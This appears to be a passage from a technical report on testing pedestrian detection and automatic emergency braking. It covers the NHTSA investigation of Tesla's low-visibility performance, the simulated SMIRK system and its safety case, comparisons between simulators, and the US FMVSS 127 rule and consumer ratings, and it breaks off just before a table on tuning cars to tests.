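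Tesla had until 12 August to reply, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the answers, including those on the crash data, "Radar Saves Us" and photon counting. On 5 December, 试驾备忘录 (2026) still treated the investigation as open in *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* ("NHTSA investigates FSD low-visibility crashes: is the lack of radar to blame?"). The item is AI-generated, so it is weak evidence of the current status.

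### Recognising a blocked view

NHTSA defines the alleged defect as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Detecting that state is a separate ability from detecting people. A detector produces no boxes on an empty road and may also produce none on a road hidden by dust, so the software needs some other sign to tell the two apart.

A car could recognise a poor camera view when lane markings disappear at a shorter distance than usual, when large areas of the image turn white or lose their sharp edges, or when radar detects an object that the camera does not. Developers can also train a model on images of fog, glare and dust to recognise a poor view directly. Tesla appears to have done this, since NHTSA asks for the training data and cut-off points of two such updates, which Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker.

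Like a detector, a model of this kind can miss a blocked view or report one when the view is clear, and moving its cut-off to reduce one error increases the other. NHTSA evidently suspects that reducing needless braking could have led to more missed detections. It asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to prevent false detections and needless slowing in poor visibility, and whether those changes had this effect.

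Even a correct warning can come too late. Suppose a driver needs 2.5 seconds to understand an alert and start braking, and the car then slows at 7 m/s². The distance it needs is:

distance = 2.5v + v² / (2 × 7)

At 100 km/h, a driver needs about 125 metres to stop. If the car enters fog in which the driver can make out a pedestrian only 50 metres away, an alert at the edge of the fog won't be enough, because the driver could stop in time only at about 51 km/h or less. A system that recognises a blocked view should therefore slow the car as well as alert the driver.

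### Testing for late warnings and needless ones

Before testers can score a warning, they have to decide when it was due. Visibility in metres is a poor guide, because a detector may cope with fog that looks thick to a person and fail in glare that looks mild. A better reference is the distance at which the same car detects a pedestrian dummy. Feifel and colleagues' braking formula requires about 60 metres at 60 km/h on a slippery road. Suppose the car's detection distance falls as testers turn up a lamp that imitates low sun:

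| Lamp | Dummy detected at | Warning at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 95 m | Needless |
| Low | 80 m | Needless |
| Medium | 40 m | Needed |
| High | 10 m | Needed |

Testers should then repeat every run on an empty road. A system might detect that its view is impaired only when an object it was tracking disappears. Such a system would give no warning if the cameras were blocked before anyone came into view. The runs should include gradual changes, such as thickening fog, as well as sudden ones, such as driving over a hill into the sun. Software that compares each frame with the last few seconds may detect a sudden change but miss a slow one.

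NHTSA's letter asks Tesla for the time between each step, from the moment an obstruction comes into view to recognition, alert and disengagement. Those intervals would also make good test measures, together with a count of needless warnings:

| Measure | What testers record | Failure it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition time | Time from the start of the blocked view to the software's internal signal | Slow recognition |
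| Alert delay | Time from that signal to a light or sound for the driver | A signal that reaches the driver late or never |
| Warning margin | Seconds to impact when the alert starts, minus the seconds needed to react and stop, both counted at the car's original speed | An alert too late to use |
| Missed warnings | Share of runs with a blocked view and no alert | No recognition |
| Needless warnings | Alerts per 100 hours in which the detection distance stayed long enough | Alerts that drivers learn to ignore |

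The warning margin should be a number rather than a pass or fail. At 100 km/h, the driver in the earlier example needs about 125 metres to react and stop, which the car covers in 4.5 seconds at that speed. If the alert starts 2 seconds before the car would reach a pedestrian, the margin is 2 − 4.5 = −2.5 seconds, and the car hits the pedestrian at full speed because the driver has not yet braked. If a new version of the software raised the margin to −0.5 seconds, the car would still hit the pedestrian, but at about 50 km/h, and a count of alerts would not show this improvement.

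Testers need long ordinary drives to measure how often the software gives needless warnings, because a few dozen track runs are too little driving to establish a rate per 100 hours. Suppose one version of the software warns in time in 36 of 40 runs with a blocked view and gives 12 needless warnings per 100 hours, while another warns in time in 28 of 40 and gives one needless warning per 100 hours. The first looks safer on the track, but it may not be safer in use if drivers stop reacting to its warnings.

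Measuring that requires real drivers, who should not know when the alert will come. Testers could use a simulator to compare a red alert with a chime against a silent yellow one, the change Tesla made in 2024. They should include tired and distracted drivers. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defects office, raised concerns in an email to Tesla about a feature that seemed to promote FSD to drowsy drivers. A drowsy driver may need far longer than 2.5 seconds to respond, so a warning that leaves a fully awake driver just enough time could come too late.

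## SMIRK: building a test set from safety requirements

Most of the tests described so far began with a crash, a complaint or a collection of images, but developers can also begin with the harm a system could cause and work out which tests they need. SMIRK, a pedestrian braking system that exists only in a driving simulator, is an unusually open example. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the system with a full safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The code, images and test reports are public too.

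### A braking system for an empty country road

SMIRK controls the brakes of a simulated Audi A4 in Pro-SiVIC, a commercial simulator. The car has one radar and one forward-facing camera with a resolution of 752 by 480 pixels. The software decides whether to brake in five steps:

1. The radar tracks an object, and the software calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object keep their speed and direction.
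2. If that time is under 4 seconds, a small YOLOv5 detector looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image.
3. If it finds one, a second model checks whether that part of the image resembles the training images.
4. A few simple rules remove impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The operational design domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane asphalt road through green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. At 70 km/h the car covers 78 metres in 4 seconds, just within the 80-metre range in most of SMIRK's requirements.

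### From a hazard to a verdict

The SMIRK team followed AMLAS, a University of York method for building a safety case for a learned component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each ending with a written argument that links claims to evidence. A team may have to return to an earlier stage after a bad result.

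| AMLAS stage | What the SMIRK team did |
|---|---|
| Scope | Identified the hazards that the learned component must control |
| Requirements | Set numerical limits, which reviewers from the partner organisations inspected |
| Data | Specified what the images must show, then generated three separate sets |
| Learning | Trained the detector and tested it on the second set |
| Verification | Had engineers who had not developed the detector test it on the third set |
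| Deployment | Ran the complete braking system in simulated encounters |

The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe but easier to control, because the driver can still brake but can do nothing about sudden ghost braking.

The first hazard leads to a test on children as follows:

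1. **Hazard:** SMIRK misses a pedestrian and does not brake.
2. **Requirement on the component:** it must identify the pedestrian whenever the radar predicts a collision within 4 seconds.
3. **Numerical limit:** it may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
4. **Data requirement:** the images must include every type of pedestrian expected in the operational design domain.
5. **Test slice:** testers score children separately.
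6. **Verdict:** the component missed 0.81% of children within 50 metres, so it passed.

In the fourth step, Borg and colleagues took the expected types of pedestrian from the simulator's catalogue of human figures. They used eight figures: three men and three women in casual or business clothes, a boy, and a male construction worker. They relied on the catalogue, so they had no reason to include wheelchair users or girls in the tests. A team working on a real car would need accident records and street observations to decide which pedestrians to include.

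Each figure walked or ran through the same 616 scenes, which varied in speed, direction and distance. The detector learned from images of two men and one woman. The second set contained another man and woman. The third set, used for the final test, contained a woman, the boy and the construction worker, none of whom the detector had seen before, although the road and the light were the same. This set has 208,884 images, but nearly all come from 1,848 simulated walks, and neighbouring frames are almost identical, so it contains far fewer independent tests than images.

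### Required and measured values

The results on the third set were:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With the check for unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per 1,000 images within 80 m | At most 1 | 2.1 | 0.15 |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

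The first result is only a narrow pass because the calculation divides the people found by all the images, including those with nobody in them. Even a perfect detector would have scored only about 96.3%. In the images with a pedestrian, the detector alone found 99.9% of the people and the complete component found 98.0%.

The limit used in the last row is a more serious problem. SMIRK's written requirement is that in 99% of five-frame sequences, the component must not miss a pedestrian in more than one frame. That allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, but the test allowed 3%, and Borg and colleagues do not explain the change. The detector alone would have met either limit. With the check, the component met the 3% limit but would have failed the 1% limit.

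The detector alone failed the limit on false alarms. It made 330 within 80 metres, about half of them on simulated pyramids. The pyramid alarms were examples of ghost braking, and the check removed all of them. The other half were boxes around children that overlapped too little with the correct box to count as detections. These were not ghost braking, because braking for a child would be right even if the box was badly placed.

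### Slices that the overall verdict hides

Borg and colleagues scored eight slices of the third set separately. Their counts give these miss rates for four of them:

| Slice | Detector alone | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| People cut off by the edge of the image | 16% | 22% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Construction worker | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| Woman | 0.11% | 0.13% |

The result for children is better than it looks, because 93% of the misses were more than 80 metres away, outside the range of the requirements. Borg and colleagues recorded the problem in a log of known errors and attributed it to the small number of pixels a distant child covers. They showed separately that the component met the main limits for children at closer range.

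The component fails more clearly on people at the edge of the image. They are all close to the car, because the camera's view is so wide that a distant pedestrian near the road doesn't touch its edge. The miss rate of 16 or 22% is well above the 7% allowed within 50 metres. The component still passed because Borg and colleagues applied the limit to everyone in that range together, and this slice contained only 1,031 images. They logged this weakness too, describing it as expected because partly hidden people are known to be difficult to detect. The slice also doesn't test detection of people hidden behind a parked car, since the simulated road has no other vehicles.

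The construction worker did not appear in the log. Borg and colleagues reported his results under "male pedestrians", although he was the only man in the third set. The check added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of him. The child walked through the same scenes and appears in 30,731 images at that range, so the worker's miss rate there was roughly:

2,546 / 30,731 ≈ 8.3%

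That is above the 7% limit. If the worker also accounts for the same share of the added five-frame failures, about 6% of his sequences had two or more misses, twice the looser limit. Once the check was running, he was a bigger problem than children within the range that matters, although Borg and colleagues call children "the most troublesome slice".

The second image set had not revealed this weakness. The check added only about 20 misses there, because the man and woman in that set wore casual and business clothes like the figures used in training. Keeping the worker for the final test exposed the weakness, but it would have counted as a failed requirement only if "men within 50 metres" had been scored as a separate slice. Testers who have both a list of people and a list of distances should score combinations of the two as well as each list separately.

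### How the check rejects unfamiliar inputs

The check uses an autoencoder, a model that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. SMIRK's version reduces the image to 1,024 numbers. It was trained on the detector's training images, so it should rebuild similar images accurately and unfamiliar ones poorly. If the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image exceeds 0.004, the software rejects the detection and the car does not brake.

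Borg and colleagues first gave the autoencoder the entire camera image. It showed promise at detecting large changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a strange object changed too little of the image to stand out. They then gave it only the part of the image inside the detector's box, stretched to a fixed shape. This made it better at rejecting such objects, but less suited to detecting that the car had left its operational design domain, because it no longer received most of the scene.

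To test the check, the team sent five plain shapes across the road, each in 20 scenes. Cylinders appeared in the development images, spheres and cones in the second set, and cubes and pyramids in the third. The detector sometimes classified cones, spheres and pyramids as people, but the check rejected every such error.

These shapes are an easy test because they have no clothes, limbs or surface detail, and nothing else appears on the simulated road unless someone adds it. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this severely limits the variety of non-human examples. They did not test mannequins or printed figures, which might resemble the training images closely enough to pass.

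The check has other limits:

- It cannot recover anyone the detector misses.
- It is switched off within 10 metres, where it could not reliably tell cylinders from people. The team blames a shortage of close-up training images.
- Once it has rejected an object, the software ignores that object for the rest of the encounter. One bad frame can therefore stop the car from braking for a real person.

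The check also cannot distinguish an unfamiliar object from an unfamiliar person. The detector recognised the construction worker in nearly every image, but the check then rejected those detections. Within 80 metres, the check removed 307 false alarms but caused 2,762 misses, or about nine misses for each false alarm removed. Borg and colleagues consider rejection safe because SMIRK leaves the driver in control, but the same design would be much harder to defend in a driverless car.

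### Twenty-five encounters in the simulator

For the deployment stage, Borg and colleagues varied the pedestrian's appearance, starting point, distance, speed and direction, and the speed of the car, which gave 2,430 possible combinations. They reduced these to 25 runs by pairwise testing, which aims to include every pair of values at least once, such as a child with a fast car, but not every combination of three or more. They planned another 13 runs with plain shapes and repeated all 38 runs with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings.

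SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian runs and never braked for a shape, but the car hit the pedestrian in two of the runs. In one, a woman started 15 metres away from a car travelling at 40 km/h, and the car slowed to 11 km/h before it hit her. In the other, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car, which was travelling at 58 km/h, had barely slowed when it hit her.

Borg and colleagues counted both runs as passes because the requirement was to start emergency braking, and SMIRK did so without delay once the radar predicted a collision. In the second crash, if the car had braked at 9 m/s² from the start, it would have stopped after about 14 metres, just short of the woman, who would have covered a little over 5 metres in that time. The impact at nearly full speed suggests that either the radar or the brakes took about a second to respond. The reported delay of zero would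 not include this lag, because it covers only the time between the radar's warning and the decision to brake.

The construction worker appeared in four of the 25 runs, and SMIRK braked for him each time. Four runs are too few to rule out a problem that affected about one in twelve of his images at close range.

### Letting an algorithm look for failures

SMIRK's runs followed a fixed plan. In search-based testing, an algorithm instead uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones, looking for more dangerous scenes. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, used this method on PeVi, an industrial system that warns drivers about pedestrians. The SMIRK team based its design on PeVi.

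The scene was a straight road with one pedestrian crossing from the right. The algorithm could change five numbers: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and direction, and the two coordinates of the pedestrian's starting point. After each run it recorded how close the pedestrian came to the car and to the warning area in front of it, and the shortest time to collision.

The algorithm, called NSGA-II, works a little like animal breeding. It starts by running ten scenes. It favours scenes that no other scene beats on all three measures, mixes their numbers to create new scenes, and makes small random changes. A scene with a fast car and one with a pedestrian who starts close to the road might produce a scene with both. It then runs the new scenes and repeats the process, for 150 minutes in this study.

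The algorithm searches for near-collisions, and none of the three measures records whether PeVi detected the pedestrian. The testers check that afterwards. As with the CODA images, the share of misses is therefore a poor guide to how often PeVi would miss pedestrians in ordinary driving.

### The same scenes in two simulators

Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues ran the search 40 times in Pro-SiVIC and 40 times in PreScan, another commercial simulator. Each search produced ten scenes, or 400 per simulator. All 800 ended in a collision or a near miss. PeVi missed the pedestrian in 229 of the PreScan scenes and 236 of the Pro-SiVIC scenes.

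The agreement disappeared when they ran each scene in the other simulator:

| Scenes in which PeVi missed the pedestrian | Missed again in the other simulator | Still dangerous, but detected | No longer dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 229 from PreScan | 78 (34%) | 45 | 106 |
| 236 from Pro-SiVIC | 212 (90%) | 0 | 24 |

In another 38 scenes, PeVi detected the pedestrian in PreScan but missed the same pedestrian in Pro-SiVIC.

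The researchers had removed buildings and shadows to make the two scenes as similar as possible, but the pedestrian was still a man in PreScan and a woman in Pro-SiVIC, and they moved their arms differently. More importantly, each simulator has its own models of how cars and people move and what the sensors detect. In the 106 PreScan scenes that stopped being dangerous, the movement or timing must have differed, because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close enough to count as a near miss.

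The simulators also pointed to different causes. In PreScan, most of the misses occurred when the car was going faster than 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, the pedestrian's direction and walking speed separated most misses from detections. An engineer with only one simulator might have tried to fix the wrong thing. The only pattern that held in both was that PeVi missed the pedestrian in every scene where the car was going at least 72 km/h.

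Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues recommend using several simulators and relying mainly on results that agree. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) found that two simulators together predicted a lane-keeping model's failures on a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of a vehicle, better than either did alone. Borg and colleagues also advise searching with measures that depend little on a simulator's sensor models. Time to collision was the least consistent of their three measures, differing by more than 3.5 seconds in almost half of the Pro-SiVIC scenes they reran in PreScan.

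Agreement between simulators helps testers choose which failures to investigate first, but it doesn't justify dismissing the others. Without a track test, we can't tell which simulator was right about the 151 PreScan misses that did not recur in the other simulator. Testers could recreate a sample of these cases on a track with a dummy, along with some on which the simulators agree, to learn how far to trust each simulator. SMIRK needs a similar comparison because all its training images and braking runs came from Pro-SiVIC. As with rendered weather, good results in simulation are evidence of performance on real roads only to the extent that the simulation resembles them.

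### What the safety case claims

The safety case is an argument that SMIRK's pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements within the narrow operational design domain, not that a car with SMIRK would be safe. RISE, the Swedish research institute that maintains the code, warns against using SMIRK in a real vehicle. The safety case assumes that the rest of the development meets ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in car electronics and software. It does not cover the outside software tools, deliberate attacks, or people sitting or lying on the road.

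Another gap is that SMIRK's 93% limit has no stated link to the harm it is meant to reduce, although the chain from hazard to test is easy to follow. Hawkins and colleagues say that the system's safety requirements should include an acceptable level of risk, because AMLAS starts from that figure. SMIRK's top requirement is only that the car must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues took the 93% limit from an example in the AMLAS guidance and adapted other limits from earlier research. They checked that 93% was workable for SMIRK, but they did not calculate how many crashes a 7% miss rate would allow.

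Even so, the published counts are detailed enough for an outsider to find the changed limit on repeated misses and the trouble with the construction worker. An outsider could not have found either from the final verdict alone, which was that SMIRK met every requirement.

Later work has extended SMIRK's images more than its safety argument. In *PCICF*, Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) judged that SMIRK's scenes don't represent city junctions because they contain only one pedestrian. Their MoreSMIRK dataset has 104 simulated crossings with up to three people coming from each side. They used it to classify crossings in real traffic videos, but did not retest SMIRK's braking.

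Adding a second pedestrian to SMIRK's domain would require software changes as well as new images. The rule that a rejected object stays rejected depends on the scene containing only one object. With two, the software would have to track which one it had rejected. Otherwise, rejecting a traffic cone could stop the car from braking for the person beside it.

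## The US braking rule and consumer safety ratings as pass/fail tests

SMIRK's developers set their own limits and judged their own results, but regulators and rating organisations do this for production cars. A US federal standard will require new cars and light trucks to brake for a pedestrian dummy without touching it. Consumer programmes such as Euro NCAP and the IIHS ratings score the same ability so that buyers can compare cars.

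NHTSA issued the rule, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, in May 2024, after Congress had ordered it to require AEB on all new passenger vehicles. By 2022, about 90% of new light vehicles had some form of AEB under a voluntary commitment by carmakers. But that commitment covered only low speeds, and most deaths and injuries happen above 40 km/h, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). NHTSA also doubted that ratings would be enough, because only about 70% of vehicles had electronic stability control and rear-view technology when its ratings covered them.

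### Six pedestrian scenarios

The text of the rule, in the eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, sets out these pedestrian tests:

| Scenario | Dummy | Dummy's speed | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses from the right, would meet the car a quarter of the way across its front | Adult | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Crosses from the right, would meet the middle of the car | Adult | 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day and night |
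| Crosses from the left, would meet the middle of the car | Adult | 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
| Crosses from behind two parked cars on the right | Child | 5 km/h | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Stands in the lane, facing away | Adult | 0 | 10–55 km/h | Day and night |
| Walks along the lane, away from the car | Adult | 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h | Day and night |

Testers may choose any speed within the range. They run the night tests once with low beams and once with high beams, in surroundings no brighter than 0.2 lux. A separate regulation specifies the size, posture, appearance, radar echo and leg movement of the dummies.

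Under the US rule, the car must warn the driver and then brake by itself without touching the dummy. A car that slows down but still hits the dummy fails. Contact in a single run is enough to fail, and the rule sets no limit on the number of runs.

The rule also requires the system to work for pedestrians at speeds up to 73 km/h, but NHTSA has no track test for this above 65 km/h.

### Two tests for needless braking

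The rule also includes two tests in which the car should not brake, to catch cars that brake for everything. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those road crews lay over trenches. The plate is flat enough to drive over, but metal can return a strong radar echo. In the other, the car drives at the same speed between two parked dummy cars 4.5 metres apart.

The car fails if its automatic braking exceeds what the driver's own braking would produce by 0.25 g or more. This limit still allows a noticeable slowdown. A car that braked at just under 0.25 g for three seconds would lose about:

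0.25 × 9.81 × 3 ≈ 7.4 m/s, or 16 mph

Some of the 10 to 20 mph slowdowns that Tesla drivers reported to NHTSA would therefore have stayed within the limit.

Both tests are run in daylight, and neither includes anything that looks like a person. They can't show whether a car brakes for a poster or a reflection, or how often it brakes needlessly on ordinary roads. NHTSA acknowledges that the tests are not comprehensive and relies on defect investigations to deal with other false alarms.

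### One car in the night crossing test

Suppose testers drive a car 1.8 metres wide at 60 km/h, with its low beams on, towards an adult dummy that will cross from the right. They have aimed the headlamps as the maker instructs, cleaned the sensors, warmed the brakes and driven the car for at least a minute. The run begins four seconds before the car would reach the dummy's path, when it is about 67 metres away.

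The dummy starts 4 metres to the right of the line the middle of the car follows. At 5 km/h it takes three to four seconds to reach that line, depending on how quickly it gets to full speed. It enters the car's path only about 0.65 seconds before the collision would occur.

If the car brakes at 9 m/s², it has to start braking 0.93 seconds before it would hit the dummy. At that moment the dummy is still about 40 centimetres outside the car's path. A car that brakes only once a person is in its path would therefore fail at this speed, however good its detector. To pass, a car has to detect the dummy, track it and predict that it will keep walking. At 40 km/h or less, a car that brakes only once the dummy is in its path could still stop in time, but only if it reacted almost instantly.

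The track surface makes detection easier than it is on many real roads. Feifel and colleagues' formula gave about 60 metres at this speed on a slippery road, but it gives only 27 metres with the grip that the rule specifies. A person at 27 metres looks more than twice as tall in the camera image as a person at 60 metres.

Other conditions that vary on the road are also fixed in the test:

| Condition | Night crossing test | Real roads |
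|---|---|---|
| Appearance | One specified adult dummy | Any clothing, including the reflective kinds that some cars miss |
| Movement | Straight across at a steady walk | People run, stop, turn back or fall |
| Light | Darkness and the car's own headlamps | Street lamps and oncoming headlights |
| Weather and surface | No rain or fog, dry road with good grip | Rain, fog, snow and ice |
| Surroundings | No other objects within 7.4 metres of the car's path | Parked cars, signs and other people |
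| Condition of the car | Clean sensors, aimed headlamps | Dirt and badly aimed headlamps |

The daylight tests also avoid glare, because testers may not drive towards a low sun. They require at least 2,000 lux, so the rule has no tests between 0.2 and 2,000 lux, a range that includes much of dusk and dawn as well as lamp-lit streets. A car that brakes in near darkness will probably brake under street lamps too, but the rule doesn't require a test of this.

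### What a fixed procedure is good for

Because the test conditions are fixed, a carmaker whose car hits the dummy can repeat the test to find the fault and check the repair. US carmakers certify their own vehicles, but NHTSA can enforce the rule by testing them later, and a failure can lead to a recall. Every new model must meet the same minimum, whether or not its buyers care about people outside the car.

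Because the rule sets exact distances instead of requiring only "reliable" braking, outsiders can also find mistakes in it. In the child test, the original text was meant to leave 1 metre between the moving car and the parked ones. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main US carmakers' group, calculated that the permitted positioning errors could add up and shrink the gap to 0.75 metres. A car 1.57 metres wide would then have 0.15 seconds to react to the child instead of 0.35. NHTSA checked the calculation, agreed and corrected the distances in November 2024.

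### The carmakers' objections

NHTSA rejected most of the carmakers' other requests in the same November notice, also titled *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

The Alliance argued that cars could not reliably avoid all contact. It pointed out that in NHTSA's own research, no car had avoided the dummy every time at 65 km/h in the dark. Even at 16 km/h, cars failed more than a quarter of the pedestrian runs. NHTSA replied that one car had avoided contact in all its 2023 tests except three in which the car ahead braked, and that this car cost less than the market average. It added that the law allows standards that force carmakers to improve their technology. But elsewhere in the notice, NHTSA writes only that one car avoided contact "on most runs", which would not be enough to pass a rule that fails a car for one contact.

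Toyota and Volkswagen asked NHTSA to allow contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA estimated that this would cause an additional 2,192 minor injuries, 31 moderate injuries, three serious injuries and one death a year. In its data, a pedestrian hit at no more than 5 mph (8 km/h) has a 75% chance of a minor injury. The change would lose about 5% of the expected benefit of the rule's pedestrian requirements. This is a strong reason to keep requiring zero contact, unless that requirement also causes more needless braking.

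Carmakers also wanted several attempts at each test, such as letting a car pass if it avoids contact in five of seven runs, because the track surface, the weather and the dummies vary. NHTSA answered that its standard for ordinary brakes allows repeated attempts because human drivers press the pedal differently each time, whereas in AEB tests the system or a robot applies the brakes. It also noted that a worn track or a badly aimed headlamp would affect all seven runs. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a detector's output can change between runs that look identical to people. But under the five-of-seven proposal, a car could comply after hitting the dummy twice, which would be a poor result in such easy conditions.

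The objection about false alarms is the hardest to settle. The Alliance argued that a system sensitive enough to avoid all contact would brake needlessly more often and cause rear-end collisions. NHTSA called this speculative because the carmakers had no data showing an increase. NHTSA had no data to rule one out either, so it assumed in its analysis that the rate would stay the same. It reasoned that a moderate increase would not change its decision because the rule's estimated benefits were 17 to 21 times its costs.

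That margin is large, but NHTSA's plan to handle false alarms through defect investigations may be too slow. The agency opened its investigation of needless braking in Hondas in 2022, and Honda did not announce a software update until July 2026.

### A deadline that may move

The Alliance challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington on 17 January 2025. The new administration asked for a pause while it reviewed the rule, and the court agreed at the end of February. The case was still on hold in April 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

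On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* announces a proposal, though its title makes the change sound final. The public has 60 days from the proposal's formal publication to comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until NHTSA adopts the change. NHTSA also plans to clarify the permitted errors in test speed and add a procedure for checking that a car detects faults in its own AEB.

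The head of NHTSA, Jonathan Morrison, said that AEB technology "has not progressed as much as expected". In preliminary tests, 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. Two years earlier, NHTSA had cited the rapid progress of AEB as evidence that carmakers could meet the 2029 deadline. It had also found the carmakers' case about needless braking speculative, but it is now asking for data on that too.

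Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a coalition of safety groups and insurers, opposes the delay in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). The coalition finds it remarkable that carmakers would need more time when 90% of new cars have some form of AEB. But that figure includes systems not designed for the speeds and darkness in the rule, so it doesn't show that the cars are close to passing. Pass rates for the 2025 models in each scenario would be better evidence, but NHTSA's announcement doesn't give them.

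NHTSA had planned to add pedestrian AEB to the government's consumer ratings for 2026 models, but it also postponed this by a year at the carmakers' request, Shepardson (2025) reports.

### Grades instead of a verdict

Euro NCAP and IIHS use similar dummies and scenarios but give graded results:

| | US rule | IIHS night rating | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Pass or fail | Grades, with "superior" the highest | Points that count towards a star rating |
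| Clothing | One specified appearance | Black shirt and blue trousers | Standard dummy, with some changes of appearance in the 2026 rules |
| Weather | Dry | Dry | Dry on the track, plus makers' road data on rain, fog and dirt |
| Night lighting | None | None | Street lamps in crossing tests |
| Position | Crossing, standing or walking along the lane | Crossing or walking along the road | Crossing, walking along the road, or crossing as the car turns |

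Neither the US braking rule nor the consumer ratings include a test with a pedestrian dummy in the rain. Only Euro NCAP has begun to vary the dummy's appearance. This is one of the "robustness layers" in its 2026 rules, each of which changes one condition of a standard test.

Grades record differences in performance that a pass/fail result leaves out. The Mazda and the Honda in IIHS's clothing test would have received the same result under a pass/fail test, although the Mazda slowed almost twice as much on average. Grades also give carmakers a reason to keep improving a car that already meets the minimum.

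However, an average can hide a complete failure. If a car stops in nine test conditions and does not brake at all in the tenth, its average speed reduction is 90%. That could earn a good grade, but the US rule would fail the car. For rare and dangerous cases, it is probably best to require a minimum result in every condition and grade performance above that minimum.

### Fewer crashes, but not on dark roads

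The 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes mentioned earlier comes from a 2022 study in which Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without pedestrian AEB. She found reductions of about a third both in daylight and on lit streets after dark, but no sign of a benefit on unlit roads after dark, where the speed limit was 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning.

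According to NHTSA, 77% of US pedestrian deaths but only about half of pedestrian injuries occur in the dark, so a 27% reduction in crashes may correspond to a smaller reduction in deaths. Some of the deaths in the dark happen under street lamps, however, where Cicchino did find a benefit from AEB.

A larger 2025 study found a smaller effect. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers share data with NHTSA, estimated that pedestrian AEB reduced frontal crashes with people outside vehicles by 9%. This figure isn't directly comparable with Cicchino's because those crashes include cyclists, whom some of the systems were not designed to detect.

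Both estimates mostly reflect older systems. IIHS introduced its night rating in 2022, partly because of Cicchino's findings, and AAA's night-time tests showed that cars have since improved. NHTSA also cites rapid progress in IIHS's tests against a stationary car. At 70 km/h, 10% of the 2023 models tested avoided hitting the car in every run, compared with 56% of the 2024 models.

These improvements are consistent with ratings changing designs, but don't prove that they do. Cameras and software were improving anyway, and carmakers knew a federal rule was coming. To isolate the effect of the ratings, researchers could compare progress in conditions IIHS scores with progress in conditions it doesn't. They would also need new crash data for unlit roads, because a car that stops for a dummy on a track may still fail to stop for people in traffic.

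### Designing a car for the test

Published tests are meant to prompt carmakers to improve their cars, and pedestrians benefit if night-time detection improves in general. But engineers who know exactly what the test dummy looks like can also collect thousands of images of it and adjust the software until the car passes, with little improvement in detecting people who look different. The Honda CR-V's failures with reflective clothing, despite its good night grade, don't prove that Honda tuned the car to the test, since the clothing may be hard to detect.

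A carmaker could also cheat outright by programming the car to recognise when it is being tested. Volkswagen did this in emissions tests, using software that reduced its diesel cars' pollution only in the laboratory. NHTSA wrote its braking rule partly to prevent this. Before a run, testers may drive the car at "any speed, in any direction, on any road surface". They can also test at any temperature from 0 to 40 °C, during any phase of the moon, and on roads with or without lane markings. The Alliance objected that unlimited driving could wear out the car, but NHTSA replied that it would not count a failure caused by wear.

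These ranges make it harder for a car to recognise the start of a test, and they stop makers from tuning the car only to round-number speeds. Makers can still tune it to the dummy, which always looks the same.

NHTSA could address this by varying the dummy too, but it would have to publish the variations, because the law requires a standard to be stated in objective terms and carmakers must be able to certify a car before they sell it. It could publish a long list of outfits, body sizes and postures, require cars to avoid the dummy in every variation, and choose a few at random for each test. Carmakers would know the list but not which items would be tested, just as they now know only the range of speeds. The list would have to be long and varied enough that improving the system in general was easier than tuning the software to every item.

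Consumer programmes have more freedom to keep some test conditions secret until the tests are over, because a low rating is not a legal violation. To keep the ratings fair, a programme should use the same hidden conditions for every car tested in a given year, then publish them and prepare a new set.

A hidden set would also help to measure tuning. If cars do better in the published outfit than in the hidden ones, the hidden outfits may just be harder to detect. Testers can check this with cars designed before the test existed. Suppose these are the shares of runs in which the cars avoid the dummy:

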